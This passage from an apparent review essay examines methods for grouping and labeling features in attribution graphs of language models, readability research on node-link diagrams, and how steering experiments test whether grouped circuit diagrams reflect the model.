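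### Grouping by function

*ADAG*, from April 2026, compares components by what they do between the prompt and the answer. Its graphs consist of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and each prompt, it calculates two lists:

input(i) = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i, for every token i of the prompt

output(j) = m · ∂y_j/∂m, for every likely next token j

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the embedding of token i, and y_j is the logit of token j. The first list shows how much of the activation comes from each word of the prompt. The second shows how much the neuron adds to the score of each possible answer. Both include influence that passes through other neurons, with attention patterns frozen. The two lists form the neuron's attribution profile.

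Labels are usually based on narrower evidence, namely the words around a neuron's strongest activations and the tokens it promotes directly. The researchers tested 128 neurons per layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions made at later tokens. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

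An invented example with four neurons shows how the comparison works on the Dallas prompt.

| Neuron | Input from "capital" | Input from "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "Texas" | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Suppressor | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The method compares two neurons' inputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites. It does the same for their outputs and sets negative values to zero. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two results,

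similarity = 2 · s_in · s_out / (s_in + s_out),

and averages this over all prompts where both neurons are in the graph. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. For values of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. In the example, "Dallas" and the suppressor have very similar inputs (0.95) but opposite effects, so their similarity is 0. "Say a capital" also scores 0 with every other neuron. "Dallas" and "Texas" score 0.99.

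Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into k groups. It treats the similarities as links of different strengths and tries to cut the network where the links are weak. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity, the algorithm takes the eigenvectors that belong to the k smallest eigenvalues of

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2).

These give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups nearby neurons. Dividing by the totals makes the algorithm less likely to split off tiny groups and leave one huge one.

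The researchers tested this on questions about state capitals, with 16 groups and with 64. In the table below, an "opposing pair" is two neurons in the same group whose effects on every likely answer have opposite signs. "Size variation" is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean.

| Method | Opposing pairs (16 / 64 groups) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Size variation (16 / 64) |
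|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, with division by totals | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| Harmonic mean, without it | 1.3% / 11.7% | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.91 / 3.05 |
| K-means on the raw profiles | 14.4% / 10.3% | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 |
| Ward clustering on the raw profiles | 14.6% / 12.4% | −0.08 / −0.05 | 3.28 / 5.18 |
| Standard spectral clustering on the raw profiles | 20.2% / 22.5% | −0.17 / −0.18 | 3.81 / 7.12 |

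The method clearly avoids boxes that mix promotion with suppression, which is one thing people who group by hand prefer. This is partly built in, because neurons with opposite effects get a similarity of zero. The simple baselines are also a weak comparison. A size variation of 7.12 would result if one group held about 90 percent of the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. An algorithm that puts nearly all the neurons in one box is almost certain to group some that have opposite effects.

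### One box for Dallas and Texas

A more serious problem is that the profile records where influence starts and ends but not the steps in between. In the invented example, the "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons score 0.99 because both get their input from the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", even though one comes before the other in the chain.

The real groups seem to have this problem. Their labels often pair a city with its state, as in "Dallas Texas", "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Las Vegas Nevada". In the hand-made circuit for the same model, "Dallas" and "Texas" were separate groups. *ADAG* presents its result as an automatic replication of the earlier findings, and it recovers groups for the place and for the request for a capital. But with the city and the state in one box, a reader can't see the step from city to state, which was the main point of the hand-made diagram.

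More questions of the same form wouldn't help, because each one always involves both a city and its state. Prompts that mention both Dallas and Texas might help, since each set of neurons could then get its input from a different word.

### How many groups?

The researchers choose the number of groups by hand. They used 64 for the capitals, 256 for two-digit addition, and 20 for prompts that sometimes lead the model to give harmful medical advice. For the medical prompts, they found groups whose activity strongly affected how often the model gave harmful advice.

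The silhouette scores in the table give little guidance on the right number. For one neuron, the silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the neuron sits well inside its group, and 0 means that it lies on the boundary. At 0.07, a neuron is on average 93 percent as far from its own group as from the next one. At 0.19, it is 81 percent as far. The highest score of any variant was 0.27, and that variant produced very uneven groups.

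These scores suggest that the neurons don't form clearly separated groups, so many could plausibly belong to either of two boxes. Silhouettes tend to be low for data with many dimensions, and groups without sharp edges can still be useful, but the exact membership of a box deserves little weight. Repeating the clustering with 60 or 70 groups, or on half of the prompts, would show how many neurons change groups, but the researchers don't report doing this.

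The labels also give some reason to doubt that 64 is the right number of groups. Groups 2 and 7 both respond to the word "capital" and promote the first token of a capital's name, so a person would probably merge them. At least five other groups are labeled, in effect, "suppresses direct answers to geography questions". So the clustering splits some roles across several groups but apparently merges Dallas with Texas, and changing k alone may not fix both problems.

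### Labels from language models

To name a group, *ADAG* averages its members' profiles and gives the result to a language model, which writes several descriptions. A second model predicts the numbers in the profile from each description and the prompts alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. *ADAG* keeps the description with the highest score, and another model shortens the results to a label of one to three words.

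The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's on the eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The average scores for inputs were almost the same, at 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, the model scored much higher, with 0.81 to the expert's 0.65. However, the model's description was the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same score as the comparison. The expert also scored much higher on the inputs of the "say Austin" group, with 0.67 to the model's 0.44.

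Some of the automatic descriptions are poor. One begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader". Some short labels also differ between the steering results and the list of descriptions. Group 36 changes from "Los Angeles California" to "state tokens", and group 39 changes from "small state names" to "Delaware Wyoming".

### Switching off one group at a time

Steering gives a better idea of what the groups do. The researchers set the activations of one group at a time to zero and looked at the model's answer. On the Dallas question, "Austin" normally has a probability of 96.5 percent.

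| Group set to zero | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, with 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8% |
| "Capital city initiation" | "Austin" falls to 87.9% |
| "Not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |
| Any of the 21 others in the graph | "Austin" stays between 94.1% and 96.9% |

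The first two results fit the labels well. Without the neurons for capitals, the model outputs the state, and without those for Dallas, it often outputs another place in the South. The "not" in the fourth label marks a group that suppresses answers. Removing this group raises the probability of "Austin" only slightly, but it more than doubles the odds, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1. Labels with "not" are less reliable in general. Removing each of the eleven groups in the graph that have such a label raised the probability of "Austin" in five cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in three. Most of these changes were very small.

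A question about Georgia shows how a short label can mislead. The model tends to answer "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Removing the "state name bias" group made "Atlanta" the top answer, as its label would lead one to expect, and none of the other 19 ablations did. Removing the "not[southern capitals]" group left "Atlanta" at only 26.6 percent, when about a third seems to have been normal on this prompt, although that label implies that "Atlanta" should gain. According to its longer description, the group suppresses state names as well as capitals, so removing it also helped "Georgia", apparently more than it helped "Atlanta".

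In Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, the researchers describe the group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" as broadly representing capitals. Setting this group to zero on the Dallas question reduced "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent. A reader looking for the parts behind "Austin" would probably have skipped the group because its label names Sacramento.

The addition results are the weakest. Many groups look sensible on a grid of all 10,000 sums. One labeled "sums near 42" is active mainly when the sum is around 40 or 140. But when the researchers removed any single group by setting it to zero, or doubled it, the model's top answer to 18 + 24 was still 42. Removing "sums near 42" made no clear difference. The group "first operand echo" had the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. Removing it raised the probability of the model repeating 18 from about 8 percent to 24 percent,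 and doubling it reduced that probability to 0.3 percent. The model may have several parallel ways to get the sum, so that no one group is essential. Or the 256 groups may divide each of those ways into pieces too small to matter alone.

### Grouping by meaning

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. They give written descriptions of the features to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and ask it to sort them. Their graphs consist of transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Then it groups the features in three phases:

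1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, and puts each one in an existing group, in a new group or in none.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

In each phase it also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. The instructions contain several rules that a human annotator might follow. Features that promote a word must be grouped separately from features that represent it, so "say Texas" and "Texas" are different groups. Features that suppress a concept get their own group. Features for grammar or punctuation almost always stay ungrouped.

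These rules make the diagrams easy to read, but they also favor the expected explanation. The language model sees the prompt and the answer, and is told to drop groups that have no clear connection to the reasoning between them. If the model under study relied on something unexpected, such as a punctuation cue, the pipeline would probably discard the evidence. The instructions do preserve some unexpected groups, including those for competing answers.

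The pipeline doesn't need a fixed number of groups, but the number it produces hardly depends on how many features it sorts. When Patel and colleagues ran it on only the top 50 features, it made 7.1 groups on average. On whole graphs with several hundred features, it made 8.3, and the average group grew from 4 features to 26. People made an average of 6.6 groups on the same prompts. The number seems to reflect how many boxes suit a reader, and the larger groups can hide more differences between their members.

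### Do the groups match those made by people?

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with hand-made ones in 15 graphs from the demonstration of the *circuit-tracer* library. Since the "right" groups are unknown, they measured how well a description identifies a group's members. For feature detection, a language model reads a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one feature that belongs to the group. For text detection, it reads ten passages and must pick the five on which features from the group are active.

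| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The top-50 and top-100 rows are the fairest comparison with people, because the groups have similar sizes. In those rows, the pipeline leads by about 15 percentage points on feature detection and is level on text detection, which uses the passages themselves as evidence. The lead is less impressive than it looks, because feature detection compares descriptions with descriptions, and the pipeline formed its groups from descriptions. People may have used edges to group features whose descriptions differ, and this test counts that against them.

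The 93.4 percent is probably inflated for another reason. The wrong options in the test are ungrouped features from the same graph. When the pipeline sorts every feature, the ungrouped ones are those it has already rejected as not fitting, so they are easy to rule out. When it sorts only the top 50, many ungrouped features were never sorted, and some might fit quite well.

The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas" for Dallas, in 97 of 100 questions about the capital of a state or country. In two others, features for that step were present but the pipeline left them out, and in the last one the pruned graph had no such features. In steering tests, suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely. The task favors the pipeline, though, because the instructions use cities and states as examples of the specific names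 that GPT-5 mini should keep.

Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features with software costs about 5 cents, and one of about 585 features costs about 60 cents. A thousand of the smaller graphs would cost around 50 dollars, while annotating them by hand would take one person about half a year. This allows searches that nobody would do by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia and had a stronger language model rate how interesting they were. They then looked at ten themselves and judged two worth presenting. In one, the text says that a highway begins to follow "the North", and Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph has groups for rivers, although the text never mentions water. The researchers suggest that Gemma is planning ahead to name a river. "North Fork" may also simply activate river features, and they report no steering experiment to distinguish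 these explanations.

### What a high score can miss

The pipeline's groups were of little use for addition. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 prompts with two- and three-digit numbers, and it produced 1,885 groups. A language model sorted the groups' names, putting 65 percent under surface tokens, like "plus sign" or a particular digit, and 29 percent under number output in general. Only 12 names described anything like a step in a calculation. Some names, such as "year digits", came from unrelated text.

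Still, the groups scored 87 percent on feature detection in a sample of 20 of these graphs, higher than the hand-made groups had scored on the other prompts. The researchers conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals structure. The failure may be partly due to Gemma itself. The parallel paths for addition come from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma, which writes numbers one digit at a time, may not add the same way.

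A group that wrongly merged the lookup-table feature for last digits 6 and 9 with a feature for "the sum ends in 5" would score very well on feature detection, because the first looks like the second when judged by text examples alone. The test also uses no information about edges, so it gives the same result if the arrows between the boxes are wrong or point backward.

*ADAG*'s description score takes function into account, but it tests a description against the group's average profile. If a group contains both "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons, a description can predict the average very well without mentioning that the group covers two steps.

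### Where function and meaning disagree

The two methods therefore tend to make different mistakes. Grouping by meaning would normally separate "Dallas" from "Texas", because one description names a city and the other a state, but the two have the same source and effect on this prompt, so grouping by function can merge them.

In other cases, grouping by function seems better. One feature in Gemma's graph for the Dallas prompt is described as being about financial capital, such as loans and financial markets. The instructions in Patel and colleagues' pipeline require it to keep such features separate from those for capital cities. But if the feature gets its input from the word "capital" and helps to promote "Austin", it has the same function here as the capital-city features. Grouping them is probably right for explaining how the model reached "Austin", but not for producing labels that hold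 on other prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* takes a third approach and groups features by their responses to a few extra prompts about chosen concepts.

Grouping by meaning also needs parts with clear meanings. When Patel and colleagues used Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features on the capitals questions, the pipeline grouped only 22 percent of the neurons, compared with 60 percent of the features. On a question about Burlington, the neuron diagram had no group for Vermont. *ADAG* can work with neurons that nobody can describe, but its clustering puts every neuron in a group, including neurons that don't fit in any of them.

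A program could use both kinds of evidence. *ADAG* can combine more than two measures of similarity, and it suggests adding the effects of steering or the way neurons influence attention. A program could also use the direct edges between neurons, since an edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" distinguishes the first step from the second. But Anthropic prefers groups whose members promote one another, and by that standard the same edge is a reason to merge the two steps. Someone would therefore still have to specify which claim the diagram is meant to support.

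## Do readers understand simpler diagrams better?

Researchers group features, by hand or with a program, to make a diagram easier to read. To test directly whether it is easier to read, they would have to ask readers questions about the model and check the answers. Papers on circuits usually report something easier to measure, such as the size of the graph, the length of its paths, a score for its descriptions or the time it takes to annotate. Any of these measures can improve even when readers learn nothing more about the model or learn something false.

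The number of nodes and edges measures how much a reader has to look at, but it falls whenever someone deletes a feature or merges two, even if the merger hides a step. Path length measures how many steps a reader has to follow. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths, but this misleads readers if the model takes the missing steps. Description scores can be high for groups that explain very little, like those Patel and colleagues' pipeline made for addition. Annotation time measures the work of making a diagram, not of reading it. A program can label a graph quickly, but a reader who wants to check the labels still has to look at the features.

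### Experiments on reading graphs

Researchers in data visualization have tested how people read other kinds of networks. Most of their experiments use node-link diagrams, which, like circuit diagrams, show nodes as dots or boxes and edges as lines. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested these diagrams against adjacency matrices, which are tables with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two nodes share an edge. Participants saw random graphs of three sizes and three densities, with up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges.

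*Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (Fekete, 2014) lists the seven tasks participants did: estimating the number of nodes and edges, and finding the most connected node, a node with a given name, an edge between two nodes, a common neighbor and a path. Node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse graphs of about 20 nodes. On larger or denser graphs, matrices were easier to read for every task except finding a path. In a dense node-link diagram the lines cross and hide one another, which can't happen in a matrix. But to follow a path through a matrix, a reader has to find a new row or column at every step.

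Circuit diagrams exist mainly to show paths, so these results support drawing them with boxes and arrows. A table might still be better for checking a single connection, such as whether any "Dallas" feature has a direct edge to "Austin".

For a long time, there was little experimental evidence about how large a node-link diagram can get before people stop understanding it. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 studies and found a median of 49.5 nodes and 73 edges. Many experimenters used exactly 20, 50 or 100 nodes, apparently because these are round numbers. Of the 24 studies with more than 500 nodes, 20 evaluated tools for exploring a graph interactively. Participants in such studies usually see only part of the graph at a time, and the papers often don't report how large that part is.

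In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for the limit. They showed 42 graphs, each with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six times as many edges, to 22 people with a background in computer science. The participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and say how many nodes lay on it, or answer "unsure". They could not highlight or move anything.

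| Edges per node | Size from which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Edges at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

For graphs with at least 75 nodes and six edges per node, participants answered about one question in six correctly. The correct answer was always a number from one to six, so they did no better than random guessing.

The experiment also shows why reading time is a poor measure of legibility. At the highest density, participants took no longer on large graphs than on small ones. When the researchers excluded "unsure" answers, time increased with size, which suggests that people had quickly given up on the hardest graphs. Even with those answers excluded, pupil size and most measures of brain activity first rose and then fell as the task got harder. The researchers suspect that some participants stopped trying and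 gave an answer anyway. These measurements were noisy, but they fit a warning from Huang, Eades and Hong, in *Measuring effectiveness of graph visualizations*, that two people can perform equally well with very different amounts of mental effort.

### What the limits mean for circuits

Even after pruning with the default settings, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and at least ten edges per node. Readers would presumably find it nearly impossible to trace a path through a drawing of the whole graph. The path-finding results support Chen and colleagues' assumption that people understand circuits of 400 or 800 features less well, but suggest that readers start to struggle at much smaller sizes.

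In the same experiment, the number of edges alone explained about 70 percent of the variation in difficulty between the graphs, as did the number of nodes. The length of the shortest path was a poor predictor by itself. But an earlier experiment by Ware and colleagues found that difficulty depended mostly on the length and straightness of the path. Its graphs had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and 93 percent of the answers were correct. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think that readers find the right path quickly in a small graph but have to examine many wrong ones in a large graph. Shortening a circuit's paths may therefore help little until pruning or grouping has made the whole graph small.

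Most hand-drawn circuit diagrams are far below these limits. The experiments don't show whether 10 boxes are easier to understand than 20, because the smallest graph in the later study had 25 nodes. A common rule of thumb is that working memory holds seven items, plus or minus two. People in Patel and colleagues' comparison made close to that many groups on average, which may be a coincidence. Yoghourdjian and colleagues mention the rule in their survey, but consider it an open question whether such limits apply to graphs.

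It is also unclear how well the results apply to interpretability experts. The participants knew what a shortest path was, but the dots had no meaning and their positions came from a layout algorithm. In an attribution graph, a node's position gives its layer and token, and its label suggests what it might connect to. Someone who reads "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" can guess the order without following the lines. This probably makes experts faster, but it may also make them less likely to notice an unexpected edge, such as the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

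A more basic difference is that these experiments check readers' answers against the drawing. If a grouped diagram shows a path that the model doesn't have, a reader who traces it correctly would be marked right but would be wrong about the model. The experiments can show that a diagram is too crowded to read, but not that it represents the model accurately.

### Summaries and bundled lines

Some studies have tested drawings that deliberately leave out detail. Yoghourdjian (2018), in *All Diagrams Neat and Beautiful, All Networks Great and Small*, developed a summary of large networks that shows how their parts connect but hides individual nodes and links. Participants could use it efficiently for overview tasks, even on very large networks. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, tested 150 people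 online, mainly on overview tasks such as identifying the type of a network with 500 nodes. Bipartite layouts, which arrange nodes in two sets and draw the edges between them, revealed the overall structure well. In their tests, matrices were the most reliable across all the tasks.

Grouping can help with questions about the whole network. A circuit diagram is partly an overview, since it shows that a place name and a request for a capital both contribute to "Austin". But readers also use it to answer questions about specific paths, which may require detail that grouping hides.

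Edge bundling can mislead readers about which nodes are connected. It pulls neighboring lines together into a thick strand. Suppose that "Dallas" has an edge to "Texas" and "capital" has an edge to "say a capital". If the two lines merge completely for part of the way, the drawing looks the same as one in which "Dallas" leads to "say a capital" and "capital" leads to "Texas". A reader can't tell which connections are real, and may assume that all four are.

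Elmqvist and Fekete point out in *Hierarchical Aggregation for Information Visualization* that bundling changes only the picture. The program still has the separate edges and could highlight one on request. Merging nodes goes further because the group becomes an item in its own right. In one program they describe, a group can take over every incoming and outgoing edge of its members. The drawing then no longer shows which member has which edge, so a reader can't rule out false paths.

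### Boxes that open

A diagram can offer more than one level of detail. Elmqvist and Fekete describe displays in which groups contain smaller groups, and the reader decides how far to open each one. Their approach follows a well-known motto of visualization design: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand." A reader of the Dallas diagram could start with three boxes, open "Texas" to see its features, and leave the other two closed.

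They also give six guidelines for designing such displays. Applied to circuit diagrams, these would mean roughly the following.

| Guideline | For a circuit diagram |
|---|---|
| Keep to a budget of items | Limit how many boxes and arrows are on the screen at once. |
| Summarize what is inside | Show how many features a box has and how much their effects vary. |
| Keep the summary simple | Don't fill the box with so many figures that it becomes cluttered again. |
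| Make groups look different from single items | Give a box of six features a different shape from a box of one. |
| Beware of distortion | Mark boxes whose members have opposite effects or different inputs. |
| Merge only as far as the result still makes sense | Stop before a box mixes features that play different roles. |

The fifth guideline is the most important one here. Elmqvist and Fekete illustrate it with a borrowed example. The Moon's surface temperature ranges from −230 to +130 °C, which matters to anyone designing a spacesuit, but the average may seem comfortable. A supernode's average can mislead in the same way if its members have opposite effects.

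They also suggest having the display add detail automatically, opening the groups with the most variation first. In circuits, the relevant variation is in the edges, so the program could open a box whose members have very different inputs or effects and keep a more uniform one, like the "Digital" box, closed.

Elmqvist and Fekete based the guidelines on a review of existing displays rather than tests with readers, and they leave experiments on the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy to future work. One of their main examples groups computer files by folder. This is easier than grouping the parts of a circuit, because nobody disputes which files a folder contains, while a supernode is a researcher's proposal that other people may disagree with.

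Neuronpedia's interface offers several of these functions. Users can select features for a smaller subgraph, group them into supernodes, and hover over or click on a feature to see its details. They can also save the subgraph and share it as a link, so colleagues can examine the same groups. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) also introduced an "Expand" button for prompts longer than 16 tokens. It spreads the tokens out and makes the graph scroll sideways, so crowded nodes are easier to select. In Elmqvist and Fekete's terms, this is a zoom, because it changes the size of the view without adding detail about the nodes. Lin expects long prompts to need more solutions, including ways to compact parts of the prompt.

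An interface like this makes checking possible, but readers still have to decide to check. They are most likely to open a box that looks odd, and so less likely to open one with a short, plausible label.

### Labels that look too clear

Researchers knew about misleading labels before anyone drew attribution graphs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. The top sentences from one collection of text often shared an obvious pattern, but those from another collection shared a different one. Someone who saw only one collection could be confidently wrong about what a neuron represented. Text examples can also mislead people about transcoder features, as they did with Ameisen and colleagues' lookup-table feature.

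Automatic labels are becoming shorter, which may make such mistakes harder to see. Lin describes a labeling method that Neuronpedia uses by default for many features in its Gemma graphs. The method prompts a language model to use as few words as possible and also shows it the tokens the feature promotes. One feature's older description mentioned locations, political words and code. Its new label is "cities", because the tokens the feature promotes most are all city names. Another feature's 23-word description, which Lin considers partly inaccurate, became "sounds".

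The short labels are easier to read in a crowded graph and in some cases more accurate. The old method had labeled one feature "citation numbers", but the next token was always "8", so the new method labeled it "say 8". However, "cities" describes what the first feature promotes, not when it is active. A reader could easily think the feature is active on city names, whereas the older description suggests a much more mixed set of texts. Lin acknowledges that automatic labels are often wrong and that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, but had not yet found an example of such a miss.

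These cases show that clear labels can be wrong, but they don't measure how much readers trust such labels. Readers can at least see from a long, hedged description that a feature is hard to explain, which they can't see from a one-word label.

### Diagrams as hypotheses

Many researchers would reply that a circuit diagram should be treated as a source of hypotheses rather than a finding. In their review for several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues distinguish methods that generate hypotheses from methods that test them, and place attribution graphs in the first group. The mechanisms in a model are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need a way to look at the data with few assumptions before they design experiments. On this view, a diagram can be wrong in places and still be useful if it suggests a good experiment and someone runs it. Neuronpedia lets users run such experiments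 by steering a supernode on the page where they built it. When suppressing "Texas" features in Gemma changed the answer from Austin to Albany, Lin called the result strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

The reply is a good defense of using diagrams in research, but it applies more to some readers than others. Anyone can open a Gemma graph and steer it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, so readers outside Anthropic have to rely on the experiments the researchers chose to publish.

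Readers also can't form hypotheses about parts that a diagram leaves out. Researchers at the company Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. According to Lindsey and colleagues, most of the features they describe make sense for this task, such as one that promotes larger numbers when the first year ends in a number close to 11. But one feature promotes even numbers after an odd one, which seems unrelated to the task. Someone simplifying the diagram would be tempted to drop this feature, although it may be the part most worth investigating.

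If diagrams are hypotheses, researchers could measure legibility by how well readers predict the results of experiments. They could give one group the pruned graph, a second group the grouped diagram, and a third only the prompt and the model's answer. Everyone would predict the effect of suppressing certain features and say how sure they are. The third group is necessary because anyone who knows some geography can guess what suppressing "Texas" would do. A fourth group could get a diagram with the features sorted into the wrong boxes under equally tidy labels. If this group were as confident as the one with the correct diagram, confidence would not show whether a reader had understood the model.

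## Does changing a group in the model have the effect the diagram predicts?

If a grouped diagram shows "Texas" as a step on the way to "Austin", suppressing the "Texas" features should weaken "Austin" and leave groups on other paths roughly unchanged. Researchers test this by steering the supernode. They multiply the activations of all its features by the same number, run the rest of the model, and record the other groups and the output. In Gemma, Lin suppressed "Texas" and the answer became "Albany". Lin also suppressed "capital", and the answer became "Texas". Each change disrupted the step that the diagram assigns to the suppressed group.

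### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it contributes to the outputs of many MLPs. Subtracting its contribution at every layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for part of layer 2's output, and this part causes 2 units of layer 3's output. The feature's decoder vector for layer 3 also includes those same 2 units. Removing the feature at both layers therefore lowers layer 3's output by 2 directly and by another 2 through layer 2.

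Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its features and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, and calculate what each MLP in that range would output if the features had their new activations.
3. Hold those outputs fixed and let the model recalculate everything after the range.

The MLPs inside the range can't respond to one another, so no effect is counted twice. But the result depends on where the range ends. Ending it early leaves out what the features write to later layers, while ending it late also fixes the layers that were supposed to respond. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DA_", which are in layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and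 to shrink if they extended the range further. An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range, which captures more of the indirect effects, but errors can build up with each recalculation.

Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns at their original values, because the graph's edges don't describe changes in attention. This is a fair test of the graph, but it doesn't show what the model would do if its attention could change. In some cases the difference may be small. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies how steering vectors, which are directions researchers add to the residual stream, affect refusals. Freezing all attention scores reduced the effectiveness of steering by only about 8.75 percent across two model families. Supernodes on other tasks may behave differently, especially on tasks that depend mainly on where the model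 attends.

Setting a group's activations to zero often changes the output very little. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply them by −1 instead, and sometimes by a more negative number. They suspect this is necessary because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if a model had a "Texas" signal of strength 10 and the group's features accounted for 6 of it, setting them to zero would leave 4, which might be enough for the model to output "Austin". Reversing them would leave −2. But a feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so reversing it may put the model into a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce.

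### From 95 to 98

The main predictions of the "DAG" diagram held. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for saying its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". But reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the "say _A" box having only one feature. Suppressing "say _A" at a factor of −5 did affect the output.

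The Michael Jordan diagram shows two paths to "basketball", one starting from a group for the person and the other from a group for the word "sport". Suppressing either group had a large effect on "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the other group, as the diagram predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for a last digit of 6 while it computed 36 + 59. This weakened the lookup-table features for 6 and 9 and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left those for "the sum is near 92" mostly intact. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number instead weakened the path for the rough size of the sum and left the last digit unchanged.

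The diagram predicts that the last digit will be wrong and the tens digit will stay correct, which fits both the 98 when the 6 is suppressed and the 91 when the 9 is suppressed. It doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the number. The model might add the remaining digit to itself, which would explain the 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 91, since 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92. These effects are much clearer than in *ADAG*, where switching off single groups never changed the answer to 18 + 24, but that experiment used another model and set the groups to zero instead of reversing them.

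Some confirmations are weaker evidence for the diagram than they seem. Direct edges are linear when attention is frozen, so changing one feature will almost always change the next as the graph predicts, and with some choices of layers it must. Ameisen and colleagues call such results "nearly forced". If the diagram has "Dallas" activating "Texas" and "Texas" activating "say Austin", suppressing "Dallas" is almost certain to reduce "Texas". The test is informative because it also shows whether "say Austin" and the answer change.

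Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually changed many features at once and checked only the direction of the effects. They also tried several layer ranges for each group and reported the one with the largest effect. Such a search makes any group look more important, even a random one, so readers need to know how large an effect it would find for a random group.

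### Testing whole graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests that didn't depend on choosing an interesting group. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in later features' activations with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph puts all pairs in the same order as the measured changes. This is good evidence that the graph separates strong influences from weak ones. The comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly labels an influence as promotion or suppression. It also covers pairs of features, not groups.

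In a harder test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how their internal states shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the agreement got worse with each further layer. The direction drifted gradually, but the size could become badly wrong, and larger transcoders did worse on size. The researchers suspect that this comes from freezing the factors that rescale the residual stream. Single-layer transcoders had similar problems with direction, and in the largest ones the errors in size grew slightly faster.

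Predictions are therefore fairly reliable a few layers ahead but not across most of the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with the success of their case studies. One reason may be that a case study passes if the right boxes go up or down at the most favorable layer, which is a much easier test than predicting the model's whole internal state.

### Probe prompting

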